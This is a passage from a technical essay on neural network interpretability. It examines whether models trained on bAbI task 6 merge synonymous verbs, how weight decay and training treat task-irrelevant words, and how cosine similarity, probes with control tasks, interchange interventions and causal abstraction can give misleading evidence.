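- A generic swap replaces the string with an unrelated one.

A positive score means that synonyms are closer together than non-synonyms. For all three levels of groups below the answer, the score started at zero and rose with more training data. The curves for different values of m coincided once the researchers divided the number of strings by vm³, so the synonyms came together at the predicted point. A synonym swap alone would be less informative than comparing the two swaps, because a network that gave every text nearly the same representation would also change little when synonyms are swapped. The synonym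 swap changes many sequences at once, so a positive average doesn't show that every pair of synonyms has merged.

At the top level, the score stayed near zero in every layer. The text contains no information about which top-level sequences share an answer. The same is true of the small example, where both sets of answers produce the same 54 strings. A model given only the strings can find A, B and C, but it can't determine whether AB and AC belong together, because they do under one set of answers and not under the other. Once data2vec has found the lower groups, a relatively small number of labelled examples, on the order of vm, is enough to learn the top-level groups.

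The reverse can also happen. Suppose there were a third answer, which produced AA, BB and CC, and all nine pairs were equally common. The first half of a string would then carry no information about the second half, so text prediction could not reveal the groups, but the share of each answer still would.

### Where contexts and answers disagree

In the Random Hierarchy Model, the same hidden symbols generate both the text and the answer, so groups that help with one usually help with the other, but this isn't guaranteed in ordinary tasks.

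Opposites are a common problem for distributional learning. "Grabbed" and "dropped" have the same immediate neighbours in the counts above, so a model that used only neighbouring words would group them. That grouping works for task 6, where objects don't matter, but not for another task by Weston and colleagues, with questions like "What is Daniel holding?", where the two verbs lead to different answers. Wider contexts could help separate them, since people in the simulator can only drop what they have already picked up. Training on the answers would directly push a network to separate the verbs in the second task, but not in the first.

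Synonyms can also differ in frequency. Suppose "grabbed" occurs in 10% of the training examples and "dropped" in 2%, and 60% of the examples with either word have the answer "yes". In the one-step formula, the term for "yes" is 0.10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.01 for "grabbed" but only 0.002 for "dropped". Both words move in the same direction, but "grabbed" moves five times as far. Yao and colleagues' equation for networks with small initial weights depends on frequency in the same way. Later training may close the gap, but if training stops early, the network could represent the words differently just because one is rarer.

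A rare word's contexts are also harder to estimate. A word that occurs a fifth as often has about 2.2 times as much sampling noise. The standard Random Hierarchy Model leaves out this problem because all the rules for a symbol are equally likely. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest extending the model to unequal frequencies, and expect that networks might then learn different groups at different training-set sizes. Noisier estimates may also have contributed to the variation among Duneau's rare "drop" verbs.

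Finally, grammar can give synonyms different contexts even when they are equally common. This brings us back to "went" and "journeyed".

### Did "back" split the movement verbs?

Duneau's vocabulary table gives "moved" and "went" a different label from "travelled" and "journeyed". The two labels have the same circuit shape and the same role in task 6, so something else must explain the distinction. Among the object verbs, "grabbed" and "dropped" share a label despite being opposites, while "put" and "picked" have a separate one, presumably because they combine with "down" and "up". The labels thus seem to record which words a verb can combine with. The most likely difference between the two kinds of movement verb is that only "moved" and "went" combine with "back".

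The sample stories are consistent with this, but there are few of them. Three stories in the appendix on Duneau's dataset contain seven movement sentences in total, of which four use "moved" or "went" and three use "travelled" or "journeyed". "Back" occurs three times, always with "moved" or "went". If "back" were equally likely in all seven sentences, all three uses would fall with those two verbs about 11% of the time. Two of the stories illustrate the same structure, so they aren't independent evidence. The original bAbI patterns have a similar restriction but allow "back" only after "went", so they don't show what Duneau's generator does.

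Her models learn from answers rather than by predicting text, so "back" could influence the verbs only through the circuits. Like "to", "back" adds one box before the verb and one after it. If the restriction holds, the boxes for "moved" and "went" have to work with and without the boxes for "back", while those for "travelled" and "journeyed" only have to work without them.

A simplified case shows how this could separate the verbs. The identity and the Z gate give the same results if only a measurement in the computational basis follows, so either could serve as a movement verb in a plain sentence. Suppose that both boxes for "back" are Hadamard gates. They cancel out if the identity is between them, leaving the results unchanged, but with Z between them the three gates swap |0⟩ and |1⟩, which reverses the results. Training would then push "moved" and "went" away from Z, but "travelled"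 and "journeyed" could stay there without causing an error. "Back" never changes the correct answer in task 6, so the network would have separated synonyms for a reason unrelated to what the task distinguishes.

Word frequency could add to the effect. If the generator chose evenly among six patterns (the four verbs alone, plus "moved back" and "went back"), "moved" and "went" would each occur twice as often as "travelled" and "journeyed". Training would then adjust their boxes more often, including in sentences with "back", where the other two verbs never appear.

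The substitutivity test may not have compared verbs across this divide. In the pair of stories with the same structure, "journeyed" corresponds to "travelled" and "went back" to "moved back". If Duneau replaced verbs only within each label, the test does not show whether "went" and "journeyed" are interchangeable.

The unequal group sizes are a problem for the hypothesis, because a split by label would put two verbs in each group. The sizes fit only if Duneau counted the identity in the larger group. If the verbs split three to one, the labels can't fully explain the split. The original bAbI patterns would single out "went", but Duneau's own stories include "moved back".

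A first check would be which verbs are in each group. The hypothesis predicts that "moved" is with "went" and "travelled" is with "journeyed". A group containing "moved" and "travelled" but not "went" would count against it. The predicted split would support the hypothesis only modestly, because four verbs can form two pairs in only three ways. If all three were equally likely, random starting values, which the merger theory also allows as a cause, would produce the predicted split about a third of the time.

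## What happens to words that do not affect the answer?

In task 6, nobody's location ever depends on who has the football, so "grabbed", "dropped" and "football" are irrelevant to the answer. If such a word's representation can't influence the output, training leaves it unchanged or merely shrinks it. Otherwise, training has to keep it from causing wrong answers, which may leave the word's other properties arbitrary.

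### Words that cannot reach the output

If changing a parameter θ would not change any of the network's outputs on the training data, then the gradient of the loss, ∂L/∂θ, is zero, and gradient descent leaves θ unchanged. With weight decay of strength λ and learning rate η, each step multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so after T steps it is (1 − ηλ)^T times its starting value.

This shrinkage reduces the distances between vectors but doesn't change the angles. If the vectors for two such words start at right angles, they end up almost at the same point but still at right angles. The words then look nearly identical by distance and unrelated by cosine similarity, and neither result reflects the task.

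Large language models contain words like this, because their input tables include vectors for some tokens (words or pieces of words) that never occur in the training text. According to *Fishing for Magikarp* (2024), in models with a separate output table, the input vectors of these tokens shrink toward zero under weight decay and otherwise keep their initial values. In *Near-Zero Token Embeddings Silently Stall Training in Gated Sequence Models*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked this for the open model OLMoE-1B-7B, which has 251 tokens with near-zero vectors. None of them appeared in a sample of 364 million tokens from the training text, and every token that did appear had a vector with a length between 0.11 and 0.60. All but one of the 251 vectors had lengths between 3.23 × 10⁻¹² and 3.50 × 10⁻¹², about what weight decay alone would leave after the model's training run.

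Something similar happens with input directions in which the training data have no component. *Side Effects of Learning from Low-dimensional Data Embedded in a Euclidean Space* (2022) shows that a network's behaviour away from its training data depends on the initial values of weights that fitting the data cannot change. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that weight decay has the same effect on such weights as giving them smaller initial values.

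Output vectors are different. To predict the next token, a model compares its hidden vector with the output vector of every token in the vocabulary. A token that never occurs is always a wrong answer, so training keeps pushing its output vector away from the hidden vectors, and all such tokens get much the same push. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove that with gradient descent and weight decay, each step multiplies the distance between two of these vectors by at most

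1 − ηλ + ηr²p

Here r is the maximum length of a hidden vector, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned that the tokens never occur, p is close to zero and the vectors converge.

When 100 tokens were held out of training, their vectors became much more similar to one another than those of ordinary tokens, even without weight decay. Lazić and colleagues found a similar collapse in Gemma 3, a family of open models with 99 unused tokens. These tokens form a cluster only because they are missing from the training data.

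The push on output vectors also keeps them from shrinking to zero. Liu and colleagues looked for tokens that ordinary text can produce but whose vectors are near zero. They found such tokens in 67 of 190 models with separate input and output tables, and in none of the 101 models that use one table for both.

### Words that training has to make harmless

A word that can reach the output causes errors until training stops it from getting there. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) compares this situation directly with the previous one. Its small network compresses 16 input features into four hidden numbers and then reconstructs the features. One feature, B, occurs independently of the others. The researchers took networks that had already learned not to report B and trained only the outputs for the other 15 features.

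B's hidden vector kept a length of exactly 0.2000 when B was always zero in the inputs, but shrank to 0.0025 when B appeared normally. There was no weight decay, and the loss did not include B's own output, so the vector must have shrunk because B was interfering with the other outputs.

Samanta and colleagues explain this with a formula. Let v be B's hidden vector, and suppose that the later stages of the network stay fixed. The loss on the other features is then

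L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv

where σ² is the variance of B, n is the number of features, and H describes how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction in the hidden space. Training with very small steps shrinks v in the directions that affect those outputs and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

For example, suppose that "grabbed" starts at (3, 4) and "dropped" at (2, −1), and that the readout responds only to the first coordinate. Training moves the words to (0, 4) and (0, −1). Neither word now affects the readout, so swapping them never changes an answer. But their cosine has fallen from 0.18 to −1, so comparing them directly would make it look as if training had pushed them apart.

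In practice the readout also changes during training. It may stop responding to a direction before the word vector's component along that direction has shrunk to zero, as in van Rossem and Saxe's theory of merging. This is less likely if the network also needs that direction for words that do affect the answer.

### What task 6 requires of its object verbs

In Duneau's circuits, the "grabbed" box acts on Bill's qubit as well as the football's, so it can cause errors. The football's qubit affects the answer only if it later influences a person's qubit.

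A box is harmless in every story if it leaves Bill's qubit alone, whatever operation U it applies to the football's. If two verbs have boxes of this type, with operations U and W, their overlap equals the overlap of U and W. This can be anywhere from 0 to 1, and it averages 1/4 if U and W are random. The object verbs could therefore all be harmless and still look largely unrelated.

If a measurement in the computational basis comes straight after the verb, even more boxes leave the answer unchanged, because the box may then also apply the Z gate to Bill's qubit. Such a box has an overlap of 0 with one that leaves Bill's qubit alone, whatever the two do to the football. A later movement can make this difference affect the answer, so longer stories constrain the verbs more.

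These requirements are the same for "grab" and "drop" verbs, so the task gives the model no reason to separate them.

The objects' starting states are even less constrained, because they can affect the answer only through the verbs' boxes. Once those boxes pass nothing from the football to Bill, the gradient for the football's state is zero and the state stops changing. This fits the four distinct object states that Duneau found. In her model, all nouns have the same state when their angles are zero, so strong weight decay could have pulled the objects into a cluster. Like the cluster of Gemma's unused tokens, it would not have reflected the task.

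An untrained model would also have scattered verbs and objects, so the scatter doesn't show whether training has made the words harmless.

The question-relative comparison is better evidence of learning. If Bill's qubit is certain to give 0, applying a random box across two wires reduces that chance to 50% on average, with the exact figure varying from box to box. Untrained verbs would therefore tend to disturb the answer in different ways, but Duneau found that the "grab" verbs were all very similar relative to the question. She also compared stories with and without an object sentence and found that adding a "grab" verb made little difference, which suggests that the verbs are not similar merely because they all disturb the answer in the same way.

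### Why the "drop" verbs might differ

The "drop" verbs disturbed the answer more, and Duneau suggests this may be because they were rare in the data. This is plausible, since a verb's box probably disturbs the answer until training corrects it, and a rare verb gets fewer corrections. But she doesn't report how often the verbs appear, and the Adam optimizer would partly compensate for rarity by rescaling its steps.

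Duneau's vocabulary contains four verbs of each kind, so any shortage of "drop" verbs must come from how the stories were put together. She says that her program sampled sentences one at a time, but not how it chose among the verbs. The program may have followed the original bAbI simulator's rule that people can drop only what they have already picked up.

That rule would make "drop" verbs rare in short stories. Suppose that each object sentence is about one of the four objects at random. If nobody has the object, someone picks it up, and otherwise its holder drops it. The chance that the nth object sentence has a "drop" verb is then

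(1 − (1/2)^(n−1)) / 2

The chance of a "drop" verb is 0 for the first object sentence, 25% for the second and 37.5% for the third. In stories with two object sentences, only one in eight of those sentences would have a "drop" verb. Duneau interpreted a model trained on short stories, so the rule could explain the sparsity she mentions.

The rule could also cause trouble in a way that doesn't depend on rarity, because the model would never see anyone drop an object that nobody had picked up. Suppose that the football's qubit starts as |0⟩ and that every "grab" verb flips it to |1⟩. The box for "dropped" could then work as follows:

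- If the football's qubit is |1⟩, flip it back to |0⟩ and leave the person alone.
- If the football's qubit is |0⟩, flip both the football's qubit and the person's.

This is a valid reversible operation. It would never cause an error in training, because there the football's qubit is always |1⟩ when somebody drops the football. But in a story that begins with "Andrew dropped the football", it would flip Andrew's qubit and could change the answer.

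Duneau's short test stories had at most one object sentence each. If her training data followed the rule, it contained no stories of the kind used to test the "drop" verbs, and that absence may explain the poor results more than rarity does.

It is unclear whether the data followed the rule. Duneau illustrates a harder version of the task with a story in which Clara puts down some milk without having picked it up. This suggests that the rule may not have applied, although the example does not come from her data. One could check by adding a sentence in which Andrew picks up the object first. This should make "put down" disturb the answer less if order is the problem, but should make little difference if only rarity matters.

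Neither rarity nor order fully explains why "put down" caused more disturbance than the other "drop" verbs. In Duneau's circuits, "down" adds one box before "put" and another after it, so training has to make three boxes harmless together. "Picked up" has the same structure, but Duneau does not report a similar problem with it. The extra boxes may therefore matter only when combined with rarity or order.

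In the harder version of the task, objects can reveal where people are, because people can only handle objects in the same place as them. In Duneau's example, Clara moves to the park and puts down the milk, and Andrew then picks it up. Andrew must therefore be in the park, even though his location isn't given. Picking up the football instead wouldn't reveal where he is, so "milk" and "football" are no longer equivalent. Verbs for dropping and grabbing would also differ, since a dropped object stays where it is but a grabbed one moves with the person holding it. Duneau didn't use this rule in her data, but training a model with it would favor separating the words that task 6 allows to be scattered.

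### Suppressed features can still be decoded

A network can stop a feature from affecting its answer without deleting the feature. Hermann and Lampinen provided early evidence of this in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), using artificial images that each showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They trained two standard image networks, AlexNet and ResNet-50, to name one of these features, using seven of the ten values of each. The other two features were uncorrelated with the answer. The researchers then froze each network and trained linear decoders to identify all three features from its upper layers.

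Even before training, the decoders identified every feature more often than the 14.3% expected from guessing, and they identified colour perfectly from some layers. Training made the target feature easier to decode unless accuracy was already 100%. It made the irrelevant features harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above 14.3%.

The pattern was the same for images of large letters made of copies of a smaller letter. In an untrained AlexNet, decoders could identify either letter from the last convolutional layer more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training the network to name one letter partly suppressed information about the other.

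When one feature predicted the answer perfectly, training suppressed another feature that was only partly correlated with the answer, by roughly the same amount at most levels of correlation. The partly correlated feature became slightly easier to decode than in the untrained network only when the two features matched in 90% of images. Likewise, an incidental correlation between an object verb and the answer might have little effect on how a network represents the verb if the movement sentences fully determine the answer and are easy to use.

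Hermann and Lampinen also trained a small network on lists of 32 zeros and ones. Decoders could recover single irrelevant inputs from its last hidden layer with about 80% accuracy, but had difficulty recovering complicated combinations of them. The surviving irrelevant information may therefore be mostly what passes through the layers without special processing. In the image experiments, networks trained on different features resembled untrained networks more than they resembled each other.

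Later work confirms that irrelevant information tends to persist. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) found that some networks meant to base their answers on a set of named concepts kept more irrelevant information than ordinary networks did. Only the models with an explicit penalty on such information removed it consistently, and their accuracy on the concepts gradually fell as the penalty increased.

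Whether a feature seems to have disappeared also depends on the decoder. After training had shrunk B's vector in the experiment by Samanta and colleagues, a linear decoder scored 0.508 at detecting B, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A decoder based on decision trees scored 0.718, but this fell to 0.506 when the researchers added a little noise to the hidden numbers, so the remaining trace of B was fragile. Hermann and Lampinen used linear decoders on their image networks, so they may have underestimated how much irrelevant information was left.

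A network may not use every feature that a decoder can find in it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Representation biases* that how strongly a network represents a feature is a poor guide to that feature's role in the computation, even among the features the network needs.

Irrelevant inputs can also affect the representations of relevant ones. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that keep training on new examples after they have mastered a task. The irrelevant part of the examples acts as noise in the updates, and the representations of relevant inputs slowly drift while performance stays the same. In a two-layer linear network with weight decay, the rate of drift is roughly proportional to

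(k − 1)(k + 2 + (n − k)s/2)

where k is the number of relevant input directions, each with variance 1, and n − k is the number of irrelevant ones, each with variance s. If k is 3, adding 100 irrelevant directions with a variance of 0.1 doubles the rate.

The drift rotates the relevant representations together, so it should not split or merge groups of words. In a simulation with a nonlinear network, the similarities between hidden vectors stayed stable even as the vectors changed. If a similar network kept training on bAbI stories, sentences about the football could move the vectors for "kitchen" and "office" without changing any answers or how similar the two vectors are.

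## What can be established from one trained model?

Researchers often have only one trained model to examine, as Duneau did. They can measure how similar its representations of two words are, train a small classifier to read a property from the representations, replace one representation with another, or search for inputs that the model doesn't distinguish. High similarity is weak evidence that the model uses a group of words. Replacement gives stronger evidence if the researchers don't have too much freedom in choosing what to replace.

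### Similarity and its baselines

In GPT-Neo, a small open language model, almost any two tokens have vectors similar enough to suggest that they are synonyms. Neel Nanda's *Mech Interp Puzzle 1* (2023) compares the vectors of 5,000 random tokens and finds an average cosine above 0.9. In GPT-2 Small, a model of about the same size, the average is close to 0.3.

Nanda's explanation is that all of GPT-Neo's vectors share one large component. A typical token has a cosine of about 0.95 with the mean vector. If two tokens each have this cosine with the mean and are otherwise unrelated, their cosine with each other is 0.95², or about 0.90.

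The same thing happens with these four vectors:

- "went" = (10, 2)
- "journeyed" = (10, 1)
- "grabbed" = (10, −1)
- "dropped" = (10, −2)

"Went" has a cosine of 0.995 with "journeyed" and 0.956 with "grabbed", so all the verbs seem alike. After subtracting the mean, (10, 0), "went" has a cosine of 1 with "journeyed" and −1 with "grabbed".

The cosine between two word vectors depends on where zero is, and zero has no special meaning here. Adding the same vector to every word's vector changes the cosines, but a later layer can cancel the addition by adjusting its bias, a constant it adds to its result. Nanda therefore usually subtracts the mean.

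Subtracting the mean can also mislead if the mean covers too few words, so it should come from the whole vocabulary. With only two words, the cosine after subtraction is always −1, even if the original vectors almost coincided. If n vectors have equal lengths after the subtraction, the average cosine between pairs is −1/(n − 1), which is −1/3 for four movement verbs.

Part of the similarity between two words in a trained network may come from the architecture. In a wide layer of ReLU units with random weights centred on zero, any two one-hot words have a cosine of about 0.32, because the units can't have negative activity. After a second random layer, the cosine is about 0.49. A cosine of 0.5 between "went" and "journeyed" in the second layer of a trained network would therefore not be evidence of learning.

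The minimum baseline is an untrained copy of the model, ideally with the trained model's own starting weights, because two words may have started close together by chance. If they are closer after training, training brought them together, but this comparison can't separate the effect of the answers from the effect of the words' contexts.

The result also depends on where in the network one looks. Ferry, Ching and Kawai (2023), in *Emergence and Function of Abstract Representations in Self-Supervised Transformers*, trained small transformers to fill in hidden tokens on boards that showed objects against a uniform background. Each object was a fixed arrangement of tokens, and the same token could occur in several objects. The vectors clustered by token at the network's final stage, but by object in the last attention step before it. In that step, the vectors for different tokens from one object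 were more alike than those for copies of one token from different objects.

Some of their comparisons used only the 10 of the 64 units that best distinguished background tokens from object tokens. The background tokens were even more similar to one another on these units. But choosing units this way favours the expected result, and some units in an untrained network would also separate the two kinds of token by chance. The baseline's units therefore have to be chosen the same way.

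### What probes can read

A **probe** is a small classifier that predicts a property from a fixed network's representations. Hermann and Lampinen trained decoders of this kind.

When the vocabulary is small, a probe can separate two groups of words even if the network hasn't learned to group them that way. Duneau's task has four movement verbs and eight object verbs. If a network gives these 12 verbs linearly independent vectors, a linear probe can separate the two kinds perfectly, but it can do the same for any other division, including a random one.

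Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this observation into a test. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. For comparison, they created a **control task** by giving each word in the vocabulary a random label that it kept in every sentence. Because the labels were unrelated to grammar, a probe could only memorise them. They defined **selectivity** as a probe's accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control task.

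| Probe | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on the control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The more flexible probe was hardly better at grammar but much better at memorising. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

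Others objected to the design of the control tasks, in which a word always has the same label, even one like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) argued that such a task is relatively trivial and doesn't resemble language. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) proposed judging probes by accuracy and complexity together, because either one alone is easy to game. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measured how compactly the labels can be described using the representations, which penalizes complex probes.

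None of these refinements shows that the network needs the property. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, probed sentence representations for tense, subject number and object number. When the models learned their word vectors from scratch, the probes did about equally well whether or not the training task required the property.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), a paper on interventions, says the debate over how complex a probe may be was never settled. But control tasks are still used, and a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents selectivity as the way to find out whether a probe's success reflects the representation.

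Newer controls test a particular alternative explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning into another run would succeed. Early states succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting a state's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. A similar control for bAbI would shuffle labels only among verbs of equal frequency, to check that a probe for "drop" verbs isn't just detecting rare words.

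Testing a probe on words outside its training data is more informative about synonyms. Ferry and colleagues gave each object two versions that differed in some tokens and trained linear probes on only one version. In two of the attention steps, the probes also identified the other version perfectly. Memorising individual versions could not have produced this result, so the versions must have shared a code. One could likewise train a probe on stories with "went" and test it on stories with "journeyed".

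### Replacing one representation with another

To find out whether the model uses a distinction, researchers have to change something and watch the output. If a network has one vector per word, replacing the vector for "went" with the one for "journeyed" at one point in a story is the same as changing the word. If such swaps change no individual answer over many stories, the verbs are functionally equivalent on those stories. The test also needs swaps that should change answers, such as "Clara" for "Bill", to rule out a model that always answers "no".

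Replacing activity deeper in the network can show where it uses a piece of information. Ferry and colleagues took two boards that were identical except that one showed object A and the other object B. They then took the network's hidden activity for a missing token and swapped part of it between the boards. If this activity encodes the object, the network should fill the gap on A's board with B's token. In two cases that they describe in detail, swapping the 10 to 20 units that a probe ranked highest was enough to produce this result, while randomly chosen units required a swap of about 40.

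Probes could identify the object almost perfectly from the first attention step onward, but swapping the activity for a single token had most of its effect in the last block of layers. Some of the earlier information may have been unused, but the network had apparently been repairing single-token changes with information from the other tokens, because swapping the activity for all of the object's tokens at once had a larger effect at early stages. If a swap leaves the answer unchanged, the network may therefore have either ignored the change or corrected it.

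Two words can also lead to the same answer through different parts of a network. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, studied circuits, which are sets of components that can largely reproduce a model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the model is disabled. They varied a task's wording, complexity or subject matter, found a circuit for each variant, and tested it on the others. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 comparisons. In 86, only one did, and in 7, neither did.

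Pooling examples from two tasks can hide differences between the circuits a network uses for them. A circuit found on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box worked well on both tasks, although circuits found on either task alone failed on the other. To compare "went" and "journeyed", one would therefore look for a circuit on stories with the first verb and test it on stories with the second, instead of mixing the stories.

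### Matching a network to an algorithm

An **interchange intervention** replaces part of a network's activity on one input with the corresponding activity from another input, and checks the result against an explicit algorithm. For task 6, the algorithm could store Bill's latest location in a variable L and answer "yes" if L is the place in the question. The test then has four steps:

1. Choose a base story and a source story.
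2. Run the algorithm on the base story, but give L the value it has in the source story, and note the answer.
3. Run the network on the source story and record the activity that supposedly encodes L.
4. Run the network on the base story, insert the recorded activity, and compare its answer with the algorithm's.

If the question is "Is Bill in the kitchen?", the algorithm makes these predictions:

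| Base story | Source story | L after the replacement | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill went to the kitchen | Bill journeyed to the kitchen | kitchen | Yes |
| Bill went to the kitchen | Bill journeyed to the garden | garden | No |
| Bill went to the garden | Bill journeyed to the kitchen | kitchen | Yes |

A network could pass the first row even if the chosen activity had no effect. The other two rows require that activity to encode the location in a form that works after either verb. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree.

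**Causal abstraction** generalises this idea. An algorithm is an abstraction of a network if one can translate the network's states into the algorithm's states so that corresponding interventions have corresponding effects. In the notation of Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the requirement is

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Lᵢ is the network after intervention i, H is the algorithm, ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. Intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as intervening on the algorithm directly. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't determine where the network represents each variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*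 (2026) adds that the same two models can have several valid alignments.

Networks usually spread a variable over many units, so researchers first apply an alignment map φ, which expresses the hidden vector in new coordinates. They exchange some of these coordinates and convert the result back with φ⁻¹. A popular method, distributed alignment search, uses gradient descent to find a φ for which the network's answers match the algorithm's. The method therefore optimises φ for the same agreement that researchers count as evidence.

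### How much freedom should the map have?

Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, if the map φ is unrestricted, any algorithm that solves a task is an abstraction of any network that solves it. One assumption is that different inputs always produce different hidden vectors. A sufficiently complicated map can then identify each input from its hidden vector and arrange the coordinates to give whatever result the algorithm requires.

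Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". With a flexible map, an algorithm for this task matched untrained language models perfectly. It also matched small trained models that couldn't do the task. On another task, comparing pairs of objects, the match with untrained networks exceeded 80%. When the maps could only rotate or reflect the hidden space, the match followed the language model's actual performance more closely, but the researchers could not formally justify preferring these maps.

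The theorem has an exception for synonyms. If a network gives "went" and "journeyed" exactly the same vector, stories that differ only in these verbs produce identical hidden activity, and no map can recover which verb the story used. So an algorithm can't fit the network if its answers under intervention depend on the verb. But if the vectors differ even slightly, a flexible map can magnify the difference.

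Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that physical systems trivially implement computations if the definition is loose enough. In their view, even a contrived map shows that a network implements an algorithm, because it lets someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. A good explanation must also predict what the network will do with new inputs or after further training.

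The original experiments support this reply. When Sutter and colleagues fitted the map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low. But in other experiments their flexible maps did generalise to new test examples, so testing on new examples of the familiar kind is not strict enough. A stricter test for task 6 would be to fit the map on stories with "went" and "moved" and test it on stories with "journeyed" and "travelled".

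Restricting φ to linear maps does not fully solve the problem either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can join two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and another that controls the output. Suppose a hidden vector is (v, a), where v is 1 for "went" and −1 for "journeyed", and the network answers "yes" if a is positive. Nothing later in the network uses v, so exchanging v alone never changes an answer.

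Now suppose the map uses the coordinates v and a − v. A "journeyed" story with the answer "no" might have the vector (−1, −1), which becomes (−1, 0) in the new coordinates. Inserting v = 1 from a "went" story gives (1, 0), and converting back to the original coordinates gives (1, 1). The answer has changed to "yes", as if it depended on the verb.

*Parasite Features* found features in real models that could control the answer even though the model hardly needed them. When Llama 3.1 8B added two-digit numbers, a linear map seemed to locate the variable for carrying the one. Removing the two dimensions involved lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. The paper treats this as strong evidence, not proof, that the model hardly needed the feature, because networks can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

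Pure rotations generally worked less well in these experiments, though the paper proves that they can produce parasite features under stricter conditions. Researchers also disagree about when such an intervention is misleading. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues objected to interventions that rely on directions the rest of the network ignores. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine feature may lie partly along such a direction. For synonyms, it is safest to start with plain word swaps, which require no map, and use alignment maps only to locate where the network stops distinguishing the words.

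### Searching for inputs that a model cannot distinguish

The methods so far require someone to propose which words belong together. Benfenati, Ferrara and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Transformer Perception by Exploring Input Manifolds*, instead start from one input and search for others that give the same output. Their method uses the Jacobian J, a matrix that lists how much each output changes when each input number changes slightly. A small step v in the input changes the output by a squared distance of about

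vᵀJᵀJv

The algorithm finds directions in which this is zero, takes a small step in one of them, recalculates J and repeats. A companion algorithm moves in the other directions to find inputs that the model treats differently.

The earlier network encodes "went" as (1, 0) and "journeyed" as (1, 5) and uses only the first number. Here J is (1, 0), so the neutral direction is (0, 1). A search from "went" along this direction can reach "journeyed".

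Benfenati and colleagues tested both algorithms on image classifiers and on BERT, a language model. For a BERT model that detects hate speech, the neutral search never changed the ranking of the classes. The companion search changed it an average of 0.75 to 3.64 times per 1,000 steps, depending on the step size.

The existence of neutral directions is weak evidence of learning, because untrained models have them too. A model that answers only "yes" or "no" has two probabilities that add up to 1, so only one can vary independently. If a word's vector has 100 entries, at least 99 independent directions therefore leave the answer unchanged to a first approximation. The more important question is whether these directions lead to the vectors of other words.

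Most points along the search path don't correspond to any word. The researchers used a second BERT model to turn them back into text, which introduced its own errors, and some replacements were odd, such as a full stop in place of a noun. Because the path is continuous, the search can also miss a synonym if the inputs with the same output form several disconnected regions. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of input dimensions.

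For task 6, trying all the words is simpler. Eight people, four movement verbs and eight places give 256 movement sentences, so there are 65,536 stories with two such sentences. With 64 possible questions, there are about 4.2 million inputs, few enough to run every one through a small model. This would show whether the movement verbs are functionally equivalent in these stories, but not in longer ones or in stories with "back" or objects.

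### The same weights can have different histories

All four kinds of measurement depend only on the finished network, except for the comparison with its starting weights. In the linear network with three words, "moved" and "went" can share the vector (0.84, 0) because weight decay merged them, because they started with identical vectors and received identical updates, or because a researcher copied the vectors from a model that only predicted text. If the final weights are the same, every similarity score, probe, intervention and search gives the same result in all three cases.

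Ferry and colleagues faced this problem when they asked why their networks grouped tokens by object. Objects appeared on the boards both alone and as parts of larger composites. The groups might have formed because each object was a regular pattern, or because recognising one object helped to predict the rest of a composite. Their probes and exchanges could show that the network used the groups, but not which of these explanations was right. They therefore trained new networks on boards without composites. The groups still formed, so composites were not necessary for grouping.

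## Which training experiments separate the task from the data?

Training several networks under controlled conditions can show why their words form groups, which a single finished network can't. One comparison keeps the stories the same and changes the question, and therefore the correct answers. Groups that come from the task should then change. Another comparison keeps the question and rewrites the stories without changing which words are task-equivalent, which should change any groups that come from incidental statistics of the text. Repeating the training with different seeds (the numbers that set a network's random starting values) shows the influence of training dynamics.

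### Changing the question

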